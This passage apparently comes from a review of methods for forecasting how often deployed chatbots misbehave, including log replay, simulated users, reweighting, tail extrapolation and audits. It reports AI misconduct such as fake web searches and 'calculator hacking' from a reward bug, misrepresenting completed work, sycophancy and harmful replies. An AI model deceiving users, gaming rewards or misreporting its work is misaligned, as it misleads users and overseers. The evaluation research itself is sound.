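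Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, measured how much a model's own earlier replies matter. They took conversations in which a simulated user revealed a task bit by bit, replaced the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged", and had the same model write the final answer again. Across 2,973 conversations, scores rose by an average of only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also chose 237 conversations in which the model had done worse than when it got the whole task at once, and replaced one earlier reply at a time. In 64% of these, at least one replacement improved the outcome. The share would probably be lower in ordinary conversations. These had already gone wrong, and the researchers tried about six replacements on each, so some improvements may have been luck.

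A small average effect also doesn't rule out a large error in forecasts of rare misbehaviour. If a model misbehaves in 10 of every 100,000 replies, most of those cases could follow one kind of earlier reply. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI's self-replay suggests that using GPT-5.2's conversations changed no forecast by more than about 2.5-fold. But the two models are closely related, and Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that forecasts would stay accurate after a large jump in capability.

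Some benchmarks test models both on a fixed conversation history and on the history each model produces itself. *MultiVerse* (2025) does this for 18 models that can read images.

### Requests that aren't in the log

Users stop asking a model for things it does badly. If the old model was bad at reading long contracts, the log will contain few such requests, and none from users who gave up and left. A better model may bring those requests back. Suppose they grow from almost nothing to 2% of messages, and the new model misrepresents its work in 1,000 of every 100,000 replies about contracts and 20 of every 100,000 other replies. The live rate will be 0.98 × 20 + 0.02 × 1,000 = 39.6 per 100,000, about twice the replay's forecast of 20.

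New tools cause the same problem, since no one could have asked the old model to use a tool it didn't have. Williams and colleagues also list world events, seasonal changes and privacy updates. Privacy updates can change whose conversations the developer may use.

Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, measured how much users adapt to a better model. In an experiment in December 2023, 1,893 people tried to reproduce a target image in at least ten attempts. The researchers randomly gave them DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with GPT-4 rewriting their prompts, and didn't tell them which. If Q(m, p) is the quality of the images from model m with prompts p, the total gain splits into two parts:

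Q(new, new) − Q(old, old) = [Q(new, old) − Q(old, old)] + [Q(new, new) − Q(new, old)]

A replay of the old prompts would measure the first bracket, which made up 51% of the total gain. The other 49% came from people writing different prompts for the better model, much as bidders change their bids when reserve prices change.

A developer could try to imitate this adaptation by having a language model rewrite the old prompts. In the third group, GPT-4's rewriting removed 58% of the gain from DALL-E 3. That rewriting was designed to improve images, not to predict what users would type, so the result doesn't rule out the approach. The experiment also measured quality rather than misbehaviour, and users who learn what a new chatbot can do might cause more misbehaviour or less.

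Filtering creates further gaps. Williams and colleagues left out attachments, which is how the contracts in the example would mostly arrive, and Temporary Chats, which people may well choose for subjects they consider private. Anthropic's feedback button collects conversations only from people who choose to send feedback, so those conversations can show how a model handles a hard case but not how often such cases occur.

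### Choosing the time window

Traffic also changes while one model is in service. Williams and colleagues compared how much each rate of misbehaviour varied from week to week under a single model with how much it changed between successive models, using GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They excluded weeks with less than half the usual amount of data. The median variation under a single model was larger than the median change between models, but above the 75th percentile the changes between models were larger.

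Some of the weekly variation may come from OpenAI's changes to its models' standing instructions and not from users, and some may be chance. The study's sample of 200,000 GPT-5 conversations covers almost 14 weeks, or about 15,000 conversations a week. If the weekly rates come from that sample, a behaviour that occurs in 10 of every 100,000 conversations would appear only once or twice a week, and its measured rate could easily double by chance.

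The researchers chose long windows to cover more situations and reduce seasonal effects. Their GPT-5.2 conversations ran from 11 December to 31 January, and the GPT-5.4 replies used to check the forecasts began on 12 March. Even the newest prefixes were almost six weeks old by then, and many dated from the Christmas holidays. They now think more recent traffic would have been better. Similarly, forecasts from Bing's Genie were slightly worse on logs from the week before a test than on logs from the test dates.

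The developer of a service as large as ChatGPT can get a large sample from a short window by drawing more conversations from each day. Older weeks still help in judging how far to trust the forecast. If a rate has moved between 8 and 16 per 100,000 under one model, a forecast of 12 for the next model needs a margin at least as wide as that range. Replaying both models on the same recent prefixes, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.6 Sol, also keeps a shift in traffic from being mistaken for a difference between models.

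### What the user would have written next

A replay also stops after one reply, because the user's next message in the log responds to the old model's reply. *SimulatorArena* (2025) criticises benchmarks with pre-written user messages for producing unnatural, shallow conversations. The developer needs a model of the user to forecast whether, over many turns, people will be satisfied, come to depend on the chatbot or sink deeper into a delusion.

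The user's reply can also affect how the chatbot behaves. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found sycophancy in 18% of conversations where the user pushed back against Claude, compared with 9% where the user didn't. This is only a correlation, but Anthropic thinks that pushback makes it harder for Claude to stay neutral. A new model that disagrees with users more often would probably get more pushback and might then give in, but a replay includes only the pushback that the old model provoked.

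Williams and colleagues report that simulating several turns didn't help in preliminary experiments, but they give no figures. OpenAI adds that doing so may become important for fidelity. The result is plausible for the rates they measured, because the grader judges one reply at a time and the prefixes already come from every stage of a conversation. We can infer little from it about harm that builds up over a whole conversation.

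Emotional reliance, or encouraging an unhealthy dependence on the chatbot, may be a case where simulating one turn isn't enough. The simulation forecast 10.6 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, close to GPT-5.2's rate of 12.6, but the live rate was 32.1. If GPT-5.4 gradually draws some users into a closer relationship, its conversations will contain openings for such replies that GPT-5.2's lack. The study doesn't establish the cause, and a change in prefixes can't fully explain the threefold error because it accounts for at most a 2.5-fold one.

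### Simulated users are too easy to please

A second language model can continue a replay by playing the user. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 such simulators with 451 people. The simulators and the people played airline or shop customers in the same 165 tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the customer-service agent. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with real people and up to 77.8% with simulators.

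The simulators made the agent's job easier by giving all the necessary details at the start and rarely getting angry. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15% of people's. More capable models weren't reliably better at playing users. When the researchers gave GPT-5-mini instructions based on these findings, some of its habits became more human, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

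Simulated users were also poor judges of the agent. GPT-5.1 rated it as far more human-like than people did, overestimated how willing they would be to use it again, and slightly underestimated task success. The human data has limits too, because the participants were role-playing and had no real flight to change.

*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) found much the same in ordinary chat. The researchers summarised the task in each of 1,000 real conversations and had seven kinds of simulated user attempt it. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation. The six simulators given only instructions averaged between 309 and 2,102, while the one trained on real users' messages averaged 90. Most simulated users also gave more positive feedback and revealed more about themselves than real users did. But the simulated users all talked to GPT-4o-mini, while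 the real users had talked to various other models, so some of the extra praise may reflect a better chatbot.

*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) proposes measuring one of these faults by comparing simulated and real users on the odds that a piece of task information comes from the user rather than the agent. If real users supply 40% of the information and simulated users supply 60%, the ratio of the odds is (0.6/0.4) / (0.4/0.6) = 2.25. A ratio this far above 1 suggests that the simulator is doing part of the agent's work.

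These faults can change which model ranks higher, because they may not raise every model's score equally. Suppose model A succeeds with 70% of patient users and 65% of curt ones, while model B succeeds with 75% and 60%. If 30% of real users are patient, A has the higher overall success rate, 66.5% to 64.5%. But B scores higher in a simulation where 90% of users are patient, 73.5% to 69.5%. Simulated users who seldom object would also be a poor test of sycophancy.

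A simulator can still be useful if it responds to changes as people do, even when the overall level of its responses is wrong. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) compares how real and simulated users react, on the same real prefixes, when the model disagrees with them. It also cites a study by Kirk and colleagues in which the responses of people and their simulated twins changed at similar rates. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare agents broadly, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks to see whether the ranking holds.

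### Reweighting logged replies by their probability

The log contains people's real reactions to the old model's replies. In principle, a developer could use inverse propensity scoring, weighting each logged reply by how much more likely the new model would be to write it than the old one. This would need no simulated user, because people would respond to the same conversation in the same way under either model, so the probabilities of their responses cancel out of the weights.

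The difficulty is the length of the replies. A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and the probability of a reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The logarithm of the weight is therefore a sum:

log w = Σ [log π(token) − log μ(token)]

where π is the new model's probability and μ the old model's, each given everything before that token. Suppose the terms vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, so that the models typically disagree by about 10% on the probability of a token. Over 500 tokens, the variance of log w is 500 × 0.1² = 5.

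A sum of many independent terms is roughly normal. If log w is normal with variance s² and the weights average 1, their mean square is e^(s²), so the effective sample size as a share of the log is

(average w)² / (average w²) = e^(−s²)

| Tokens in the reply | Variance of log w | Effective share | Effective size of 100,000 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 | 61% | 61,000 |
| 100 | 1 | 37% | 37,000 |
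| 500 | 5 | 0.7% | 670 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.005% | 5 |

With a standard deviation of 0.2 instead of 0.1, the share for 500 tokens would be about two in a billion. Satisfaction with a whole conversation is even harder to estimate, because the weights of all its replies multiply. The independence assumption is also optimistic. If the new model consistently writes more formally, for example, many of the terms will be positively correlated and the variance will grow faster.

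Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tried reweighting on replies to 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Before smoothing, the effective sample was below 1% of the log for models that differed from the logging model. Even for a clone of the logging model, whose weights should all have been 1, it was 26%, because the probabilities they computed for recorded replies were unreliable. Smoothing the weights raised the effective sample above 80%, but the method then ranked 47% of pairs of models correctly, slightly worse than chance. Smoothing made the weights more even but didn't add the kinds of reply that the new models would typically write.

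Developers use related weights when they train a model on text from a slightly older version of itself. One shortcut is to weight each token separately instead of multiplying the weights. According to *FlashREINFORCE* (2026), this corrects the choice of each token but leaves the text before it as the old model wrote it. The resulting error is at most

A · T² · κ

where A limits how much one choice can change the expected outcome, T is the number of tokens and κ is the average over positions of the largest divergence between the models. In the 500-token example, κ would be at least 0.005, so the bound is at least 1,250 times A and guarantees nothing. It is useful in training, where one update barely changes the model.

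*Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) multiplies the weights only up to each token, which removes unnecessary noise from later tokens. But a user rates a reply after reading all of it, so weighting a rating requires multiplying the weights of every token in the reply.

### Methods that avoid the probabilities

Landesberg and Narayan had much more success with new replies. They scored the replies with a cheap judge and used a small set of trusted ratings to learn how to convert those scores into the outcome of interest. This method ranked 94% of pairs correctly, although the trusted ratings came from GPT-5, not people. It assumes that the conversion learned on the old model's replies is right on average for the new model's. It failed for a model instructed to be unhelpful, overrating its replies by 0.31 on average. The researchers could detect this because they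 had trusted ratings for some of that model's replies. A developer can pay people for such ratings before release, but they won't show whether users will come back next week.

Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *OTROPE*, try to correct the judge with people's ratings of the old model's replies alone. They convert every prompt and reply into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and choose weights that make the old replies resemble the new ones as closely as possible in that space. The estimate is

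(1/N) Σ ĝ(new reply) + Σ w · [g(old reply) − ĝ(old reply)]

where ĝ is the judge's score, g is the human rating, N is the number of new replies and the weights w add up to 1.

Suppose the judge gives the new replies an average score of 0.80, but overrates flattering replies by 0.2 and scores the others correctly. If 10% of the old replies and half of the new ones are flattering, an unweighted correction lowers the estimate by only 0.02, to 0.78. Weighting should raise the flattering share of the old replies to half, which lowers the estimate to the correct value, 0.70.

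This works without either model's probabilities, and replies can be close in meaning even if the new model would almost never have used the old one's exact words. Xiang and colleagues prove that the estimate approaches the truth as the data grows if either the weighted old replies come to match the new ones or the judge becomes accurate. Relying on the match adds the assumption that it captures whatever causes the judge's errors. Answers that recommend 5 mg and 50 mg of a drug may have very similar embeddings, but only one of them may be safe. The weights also can't help with a kind of reply that the old model never wrote.

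For agents, *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) instead learns a model of how the environment responds to each action. The paper compares methods only by how well they rank different versions of a policy, so its results don't show whether such a model could forecast a rate.

Reweighting remains practical when the change affects a small decision rather than the wording of a whole reply. If a chatbot decides at random whether to ask a clarifying question first, and records the probability, the developer can estimate how users would react if it asked more often. The rest of the system has to stay the same, so reweighting can help tune a model already in service but can't predict how people will respond to its successor.

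## Rare failures, unknown failures and public data

Even a perfectly realistic replay of recent conversations can miss a failure that is too rare to appear in the sample, or one that appears but that nobody thought to look for. People outside the company also have no private conversations to replay.

### What a clean sample rules out

If a share p of replies fail, the chance that n independent replies include no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. When a sample has no failures, the 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%, about 3/n.

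| Replies with no failure | 95% upper bound per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| 2,800 | 107 |
| 100,000 | 3 |
| 200,000 | 1.5 |
| 1 million | 0.3 |
| 30 million | 0.01 |

The first row is a real case. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) mentions a study that found no misgrading in 2,800 runs of a version of OpenAI's o4-mini. The true misgrading rate could still have been about 1 in 900.

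A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has a 10% chance of appearing in a million of them. Measuring a failure's rate takes far more data than seeing it once, because the relative error of a count is about one over its square root. To measure a rate of 1 per 100,000 to within about 10%, a developer needs 100 cases, which takes 10 million replies. OpenAI says its simulations can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A run of 200,000 replies would have a 37% chance of missing a behaviour that occurs at exactly that rate.

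These figures assume a perfect grader. If the grader catches only half the failures, the bound for 200,000 replies doubles to 3 per 100,000. If it also wrongly flags 1 reply in 10,000, a run of a million replies produces about 100 false alarms, and staff would have to check them all to find a single real case.

The limit matters most when each case does great harm. Suppose one failure occurs in 1 of every 500 replies and wastes ten minutes of the user's time. A failure that occurs once in 10 million replies is 20,000 times rarer, so it does as much total harm if each case wastes about 3,300 hours. Helping with a serious attack could do far more harm than that. A large enough service will also encounter such cases. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a dangerous prompt that appears once in every hundred million prompts. An evaluation with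 a million prompts would probably contain none, but a deployment with ten billion would contain about a hundred.

### Extrapolating from the closest calls

A replay usually draws one reply per prompt, but a prompt that got a safe reply may still have a small chance of getting a harmful one. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tested five open models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B replied harmfully to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely next token, but to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 tries when it sampled tokens according to their probabilities.

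Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these small chances to forecast larger ones. For each prompt in an evaluation set, they measure the probability p that it produces the harmful behaviour, and convert it to a score

ψ = −log(−log p)

which rises with p. If S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ, then extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, suggests that for the highest scores

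log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

They fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it to prompts rarer than any in the set.

Suppose the line for an evaluation with 1,000 prompts puts p at 1 in 10⁶ for the top 1% of prompts and 1 in 10⁴ for the top 0.1%. The exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4, and along the line it falls by another third each time the number of prompts rises tenfold. The riskiest of 10,000 prompts should then succeed about 0.2% of the time, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1.7% of the time. The developer can therefore predict that a prompt will work about one time in 60 using only prompts that work at most about one time in 10,000.

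The researchers tested this on Claude models with prompts that sought instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Over a wider range of sample sizes, 72% were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about 50-fold, so some forecasts must have been very far off. Most of these tests used the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little computation but is lower than the total probability of a harmful reply.

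The method assumes that the evaluation prompts come from the same distribution as the live ones and that the line stays straight. It fails if live traffic contains a dangerous kind of prompt that is too rare to appear in the evaluation, because the line is then fitted only to the other kinds. Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, measuring risk as the probability that a reply begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, whereas Jones and colleagues had found underestimates in only 34% of cases. In one of the larger misses, a forecast from 250 prompts for 2,050 others was about 60 times too low, even though both sets were drawn at random from the same prompts. A developer therefore can't assume that the method's errors will overstate the risk.

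Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself to have a more predictable tail. In two artificial settings, this cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60.

### Making failures common, then correcting for it

The other approach is to produce failures on purpose and weight them down afterwards. Angell and colleagues make an unsafe version of a model by *steering* it, which means adding a fixed vector to its internal activations as it writes. The vector is the difference between the model's average activations on unsafe and on safe examples. They sample k replies to a prompt from a steered version and estimate the real model's rate of harmful replies as

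(1/k) Σ [p(reply) / q(reply)] · h(reply)

where p is the reply's probability under the real model, q is its probability under the steered one, and h is 1 if a judge finds the reply harmful and 0 otherwise. This is inverse propensity scoring with the steered model as the logging policy.

Suppose the real model replies harmfully 1 time in 10,000 and the steered one 1 time in 5. In 500 samples, the steered model gives about 100 harmful replies with an average weight of 0.0005, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0005 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. Sampling the real model 500 times would give no harmful replies 95% of the time.

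Weights like these usually become useless over a long reply, because the ratios for all its tokens multiply. In some configurations, the researchers limit the problem by letting the steered model write only the opening of a reply. The real model writes the rest, so the ratio for each of those tokens is 1. The researchers' estimates matched those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

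The key assumption is that the steered model can produce every harmful reply the real one can. In practice, it also has to produce each kind often enough to appear in the sample. If half the real model's failures are blatant and half are subtle, and steering makes only the blatant ones common, the estimate will usually be about half the true rate. Reichherzer and colleagues saw a version of this problem when they used reweighting to estimate how often a model writes faulty code. Their estimates were sometimes far off when failures took several forms.

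The paper's own method, ALE, uses two versions of a model, one from before safety training and one from after. It reverses the change that training made to the token probabilities and continues past the original model until failures are common. It then measures how quickly the failure rate changes at that point and extrapolates back to the trained model. With about 1,000 labelled replies, it estimated rates down to about 1 in 100,000, and 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of direct measurements.

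Both methods need the model's token probabilities, and both measure the risk of chosen prompts rather than of live traffic. The measured risk depends heavily on which prompts are chosen. Angell and colleagues tested Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, on a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes. They had another model reword the request, and one rewording raised the estimated chance of a harmful reply from about 1 in a million to 19%.

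Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations in future simulations. Suppose 1 conversation in a million contains a failure, and the 1% of traffic that a classifier marks as risky contains 90% of the failures. If the developer replays 100,000 risky conversations and 100,000 others, the risky ones should produce about 9 failures. Multiplying their failure rate by 1% gives 0.9 per million, close to the true overall rate. A uniform sample of 200,000 conversations would most likely contain no failures.

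But the other 100,000 conversations would probably contain no failures, which would only show that the failure rate among such conversations is below 3 per 100,000. Since they make up 99% of traffic, the upper bound for the whole service is about 31 per million or more, at least twice the bound from a clean uniform sample. Oversampling therefore helps a developer find and count the failures it expects, but the developer can rule out others only by trusting the classifier. OpenAI describes a tool called LASER that combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to pick out valuable data for safety evaluation. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) applies a similar correction to benchmarks that models almost always pass, and finds that models with over 99.9% accuracy can still differ 2.4-fold in failure rate.

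*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs only a model's replies. It moves step by step towards prompts with more severe results and multiplies the probabilities of the steps. The researchers used it to estimate how often GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 write excessively long replies. The prompts come from a formula that turns random numbers into tokens, and the researchers warn that the probabilities are not estimates of how common the behaviour is in live use.

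### Failures nobody has named

All these methods need a failure to be defined before they can count it. OpenAI's automated audit of the simulated replies looks for failures that nobody has defined yet. The best evidence for the audit is calculator hacking, the fake web searches that first appeared in GPT-5.1. In a December 2025 post quoted by the forum user Jayjader, OpenAI attributes the fake searches to a training bug that rewarded superficial use of web tools. Calculator hacking made up most of GPT-5.1's deceptive behaviour in live use.

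Williams and colleagues report that an audit of GPT-5.1's replies to earlier conversations would have found calculator hacking before release. Replaying an old log can therefore reveal a behavior that the old model didn't have, as long as the users' requests give it a chance to occur.

This is a single, retrospective success with an unusually common behaviour, and the researchers call it limited evidence of the audit's sensitivity. They know of no other significant new misalignment in ChatGPT during the period, but their searches before and after release could both have missed some.

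Before GPT-5.4's release, the team also registered a prediction that no new type of misaligned behaviour would occur in live ChatGPT traffic at a rate of 2.9 per 100,000 replies or higher. The team assumed that there were at most ten new types, and that the audit would find any type that appeared at least ten times in its sample of about 700,000 replies. To keep the total risk of a miss at 5%, it allowed each type a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. A type that appears 20 times on average meets that condition, and 20 cases in 700,000 replies is 2.9 per 100,000. After release, the audit of live conversations found no new type, which is consistent with the prediction.

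The conclusion holds only if the audit catches every behaviour that appears at least ten times, or about once in 70,000 replies. The study does not test this with rare behaviours. If the audit needed 100 examples to detect a pattern, the same calculation would give a threshold of about 18 per 100,000. A developer could measure the audit's recall by planting ten examples of an invented misbehaviour among 700,000 ordinary replies and checking whether the audit finds them.

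The prediction also concerns live traffic after release. For a simulation of 200,000 replies, the same rules give a threshold of 10 per 100,000, which holds only if the simulation is realistic. The simulation of GPT-5.4 produced only three or four cases of calculator hacking per 200,000 replies, a large underestimate. If the behaviour had been new in that model, the audit could easily have missed it.

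### Replaying public conversations

Outside auditors have no access to recent ChatGPT logs, so OpenAI tested whether a public dataset could replace them. WildChat contains a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators let people use GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for free if they agreed to the release of their anonymised chats. Williams and colleagues took 100,000 of these conversations at random and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each rewrite the final reply.

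Forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private traffic. If the true rate were 10 per 100,000, a typical WildChat forecast would be about 24 or 4 per 100,000. WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would behave better in a category 63.9% of the time, significantly better than the 50% expected from guessing. An auditor who relied on them would still pick the wrong model more than a third of the time.

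Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extend the test to five OpenAI models. Forecasts from WildChat correlated with live rates at 0.65, and 95% of them were within a factor of 11 of the live rate. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking on WildChat conversations at a rate similar to the live one, so an outsider with a suitable audit might have discovered it. With 100,000 conversations, though, a behaviour has to occur about 3 times per 100,000 replies to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once.

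The data's age probably explains part of the extra error. People brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tasks that those models could handle, and about 67% of the sampled conversations have at most two messages from the user. In 3%, the user sends only a greeting. People who know that their chats will be published may also avoid sensitive subjects, but publishing such chats without consent would violate users' privacy. Sheahan and Carroll recommend that companies check open, consented datasets against their private records. A company could then publish the size of the errors without releasing private conversations.

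Outsiders usually can't read a model's chain of thought either. When OpenAI hid it from the grader, the average error for misaligned behaviour in the three-model test rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, an increase that wasn't statistically significant. The error grew more in some categories. In the five-model test, the error for concealing uncertainty roughly tripled. An outsider can't apply OpenAI's definition of "fabricated facts" at all, because it depends on the model's reasoning.

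OpenAI's researchers generated the WildChat replies with the company's own safety and sampling software, which outsiders lack, to match the deployed system. An auditor who uses the developer API may get different standing instructions, tools and safeguards, and the test didn't measure how much error these differences would add.

### Other companies' models and agents

Because WildChat consists of conversations with older OpenAI models, Williams and colleagues say it is unclear whether it predicts the behavior of other companies' models as accurately as that of OpenAI's. To explore this, Sheahan and Carroll ran 10,000 WildChat prompts through 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each reply contained anything misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, the tool that tests models in invented scenarios. The two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs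 of these models in the same order.

The two offline tests agree closely, but neither ranking was compared with how the other companies' models behave in live use. Both rankings could mainly reflect general quality, because a model that follows instructions poorly or invents facts would do badly on both tests, whatever its tendency towards rarer and more serious misbehaviour. An OpenAI judge may also favour OpenAI models. Replacing it with o3 hardly changed the order, but o3 is an OpenAI model too. Only the other companies have the records needed to check whether WildChat predicts their models' rates in live use.

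The evidence is weaker still for agents. Sheahan and Carroll identify six categories closely tied to agentic work, such as lying about tools and misrepresenting completed work. The raw errors in these categories were about 37 times as large as in the others. This comparison used ChatGPT traffic, which contains far fewer agentic conversations than a coding service's traffic. An outsider replaying a coding agent's sessions would need the users' files and tool results as well as their messages, and companies have even more reason to keep the files and tool results private.
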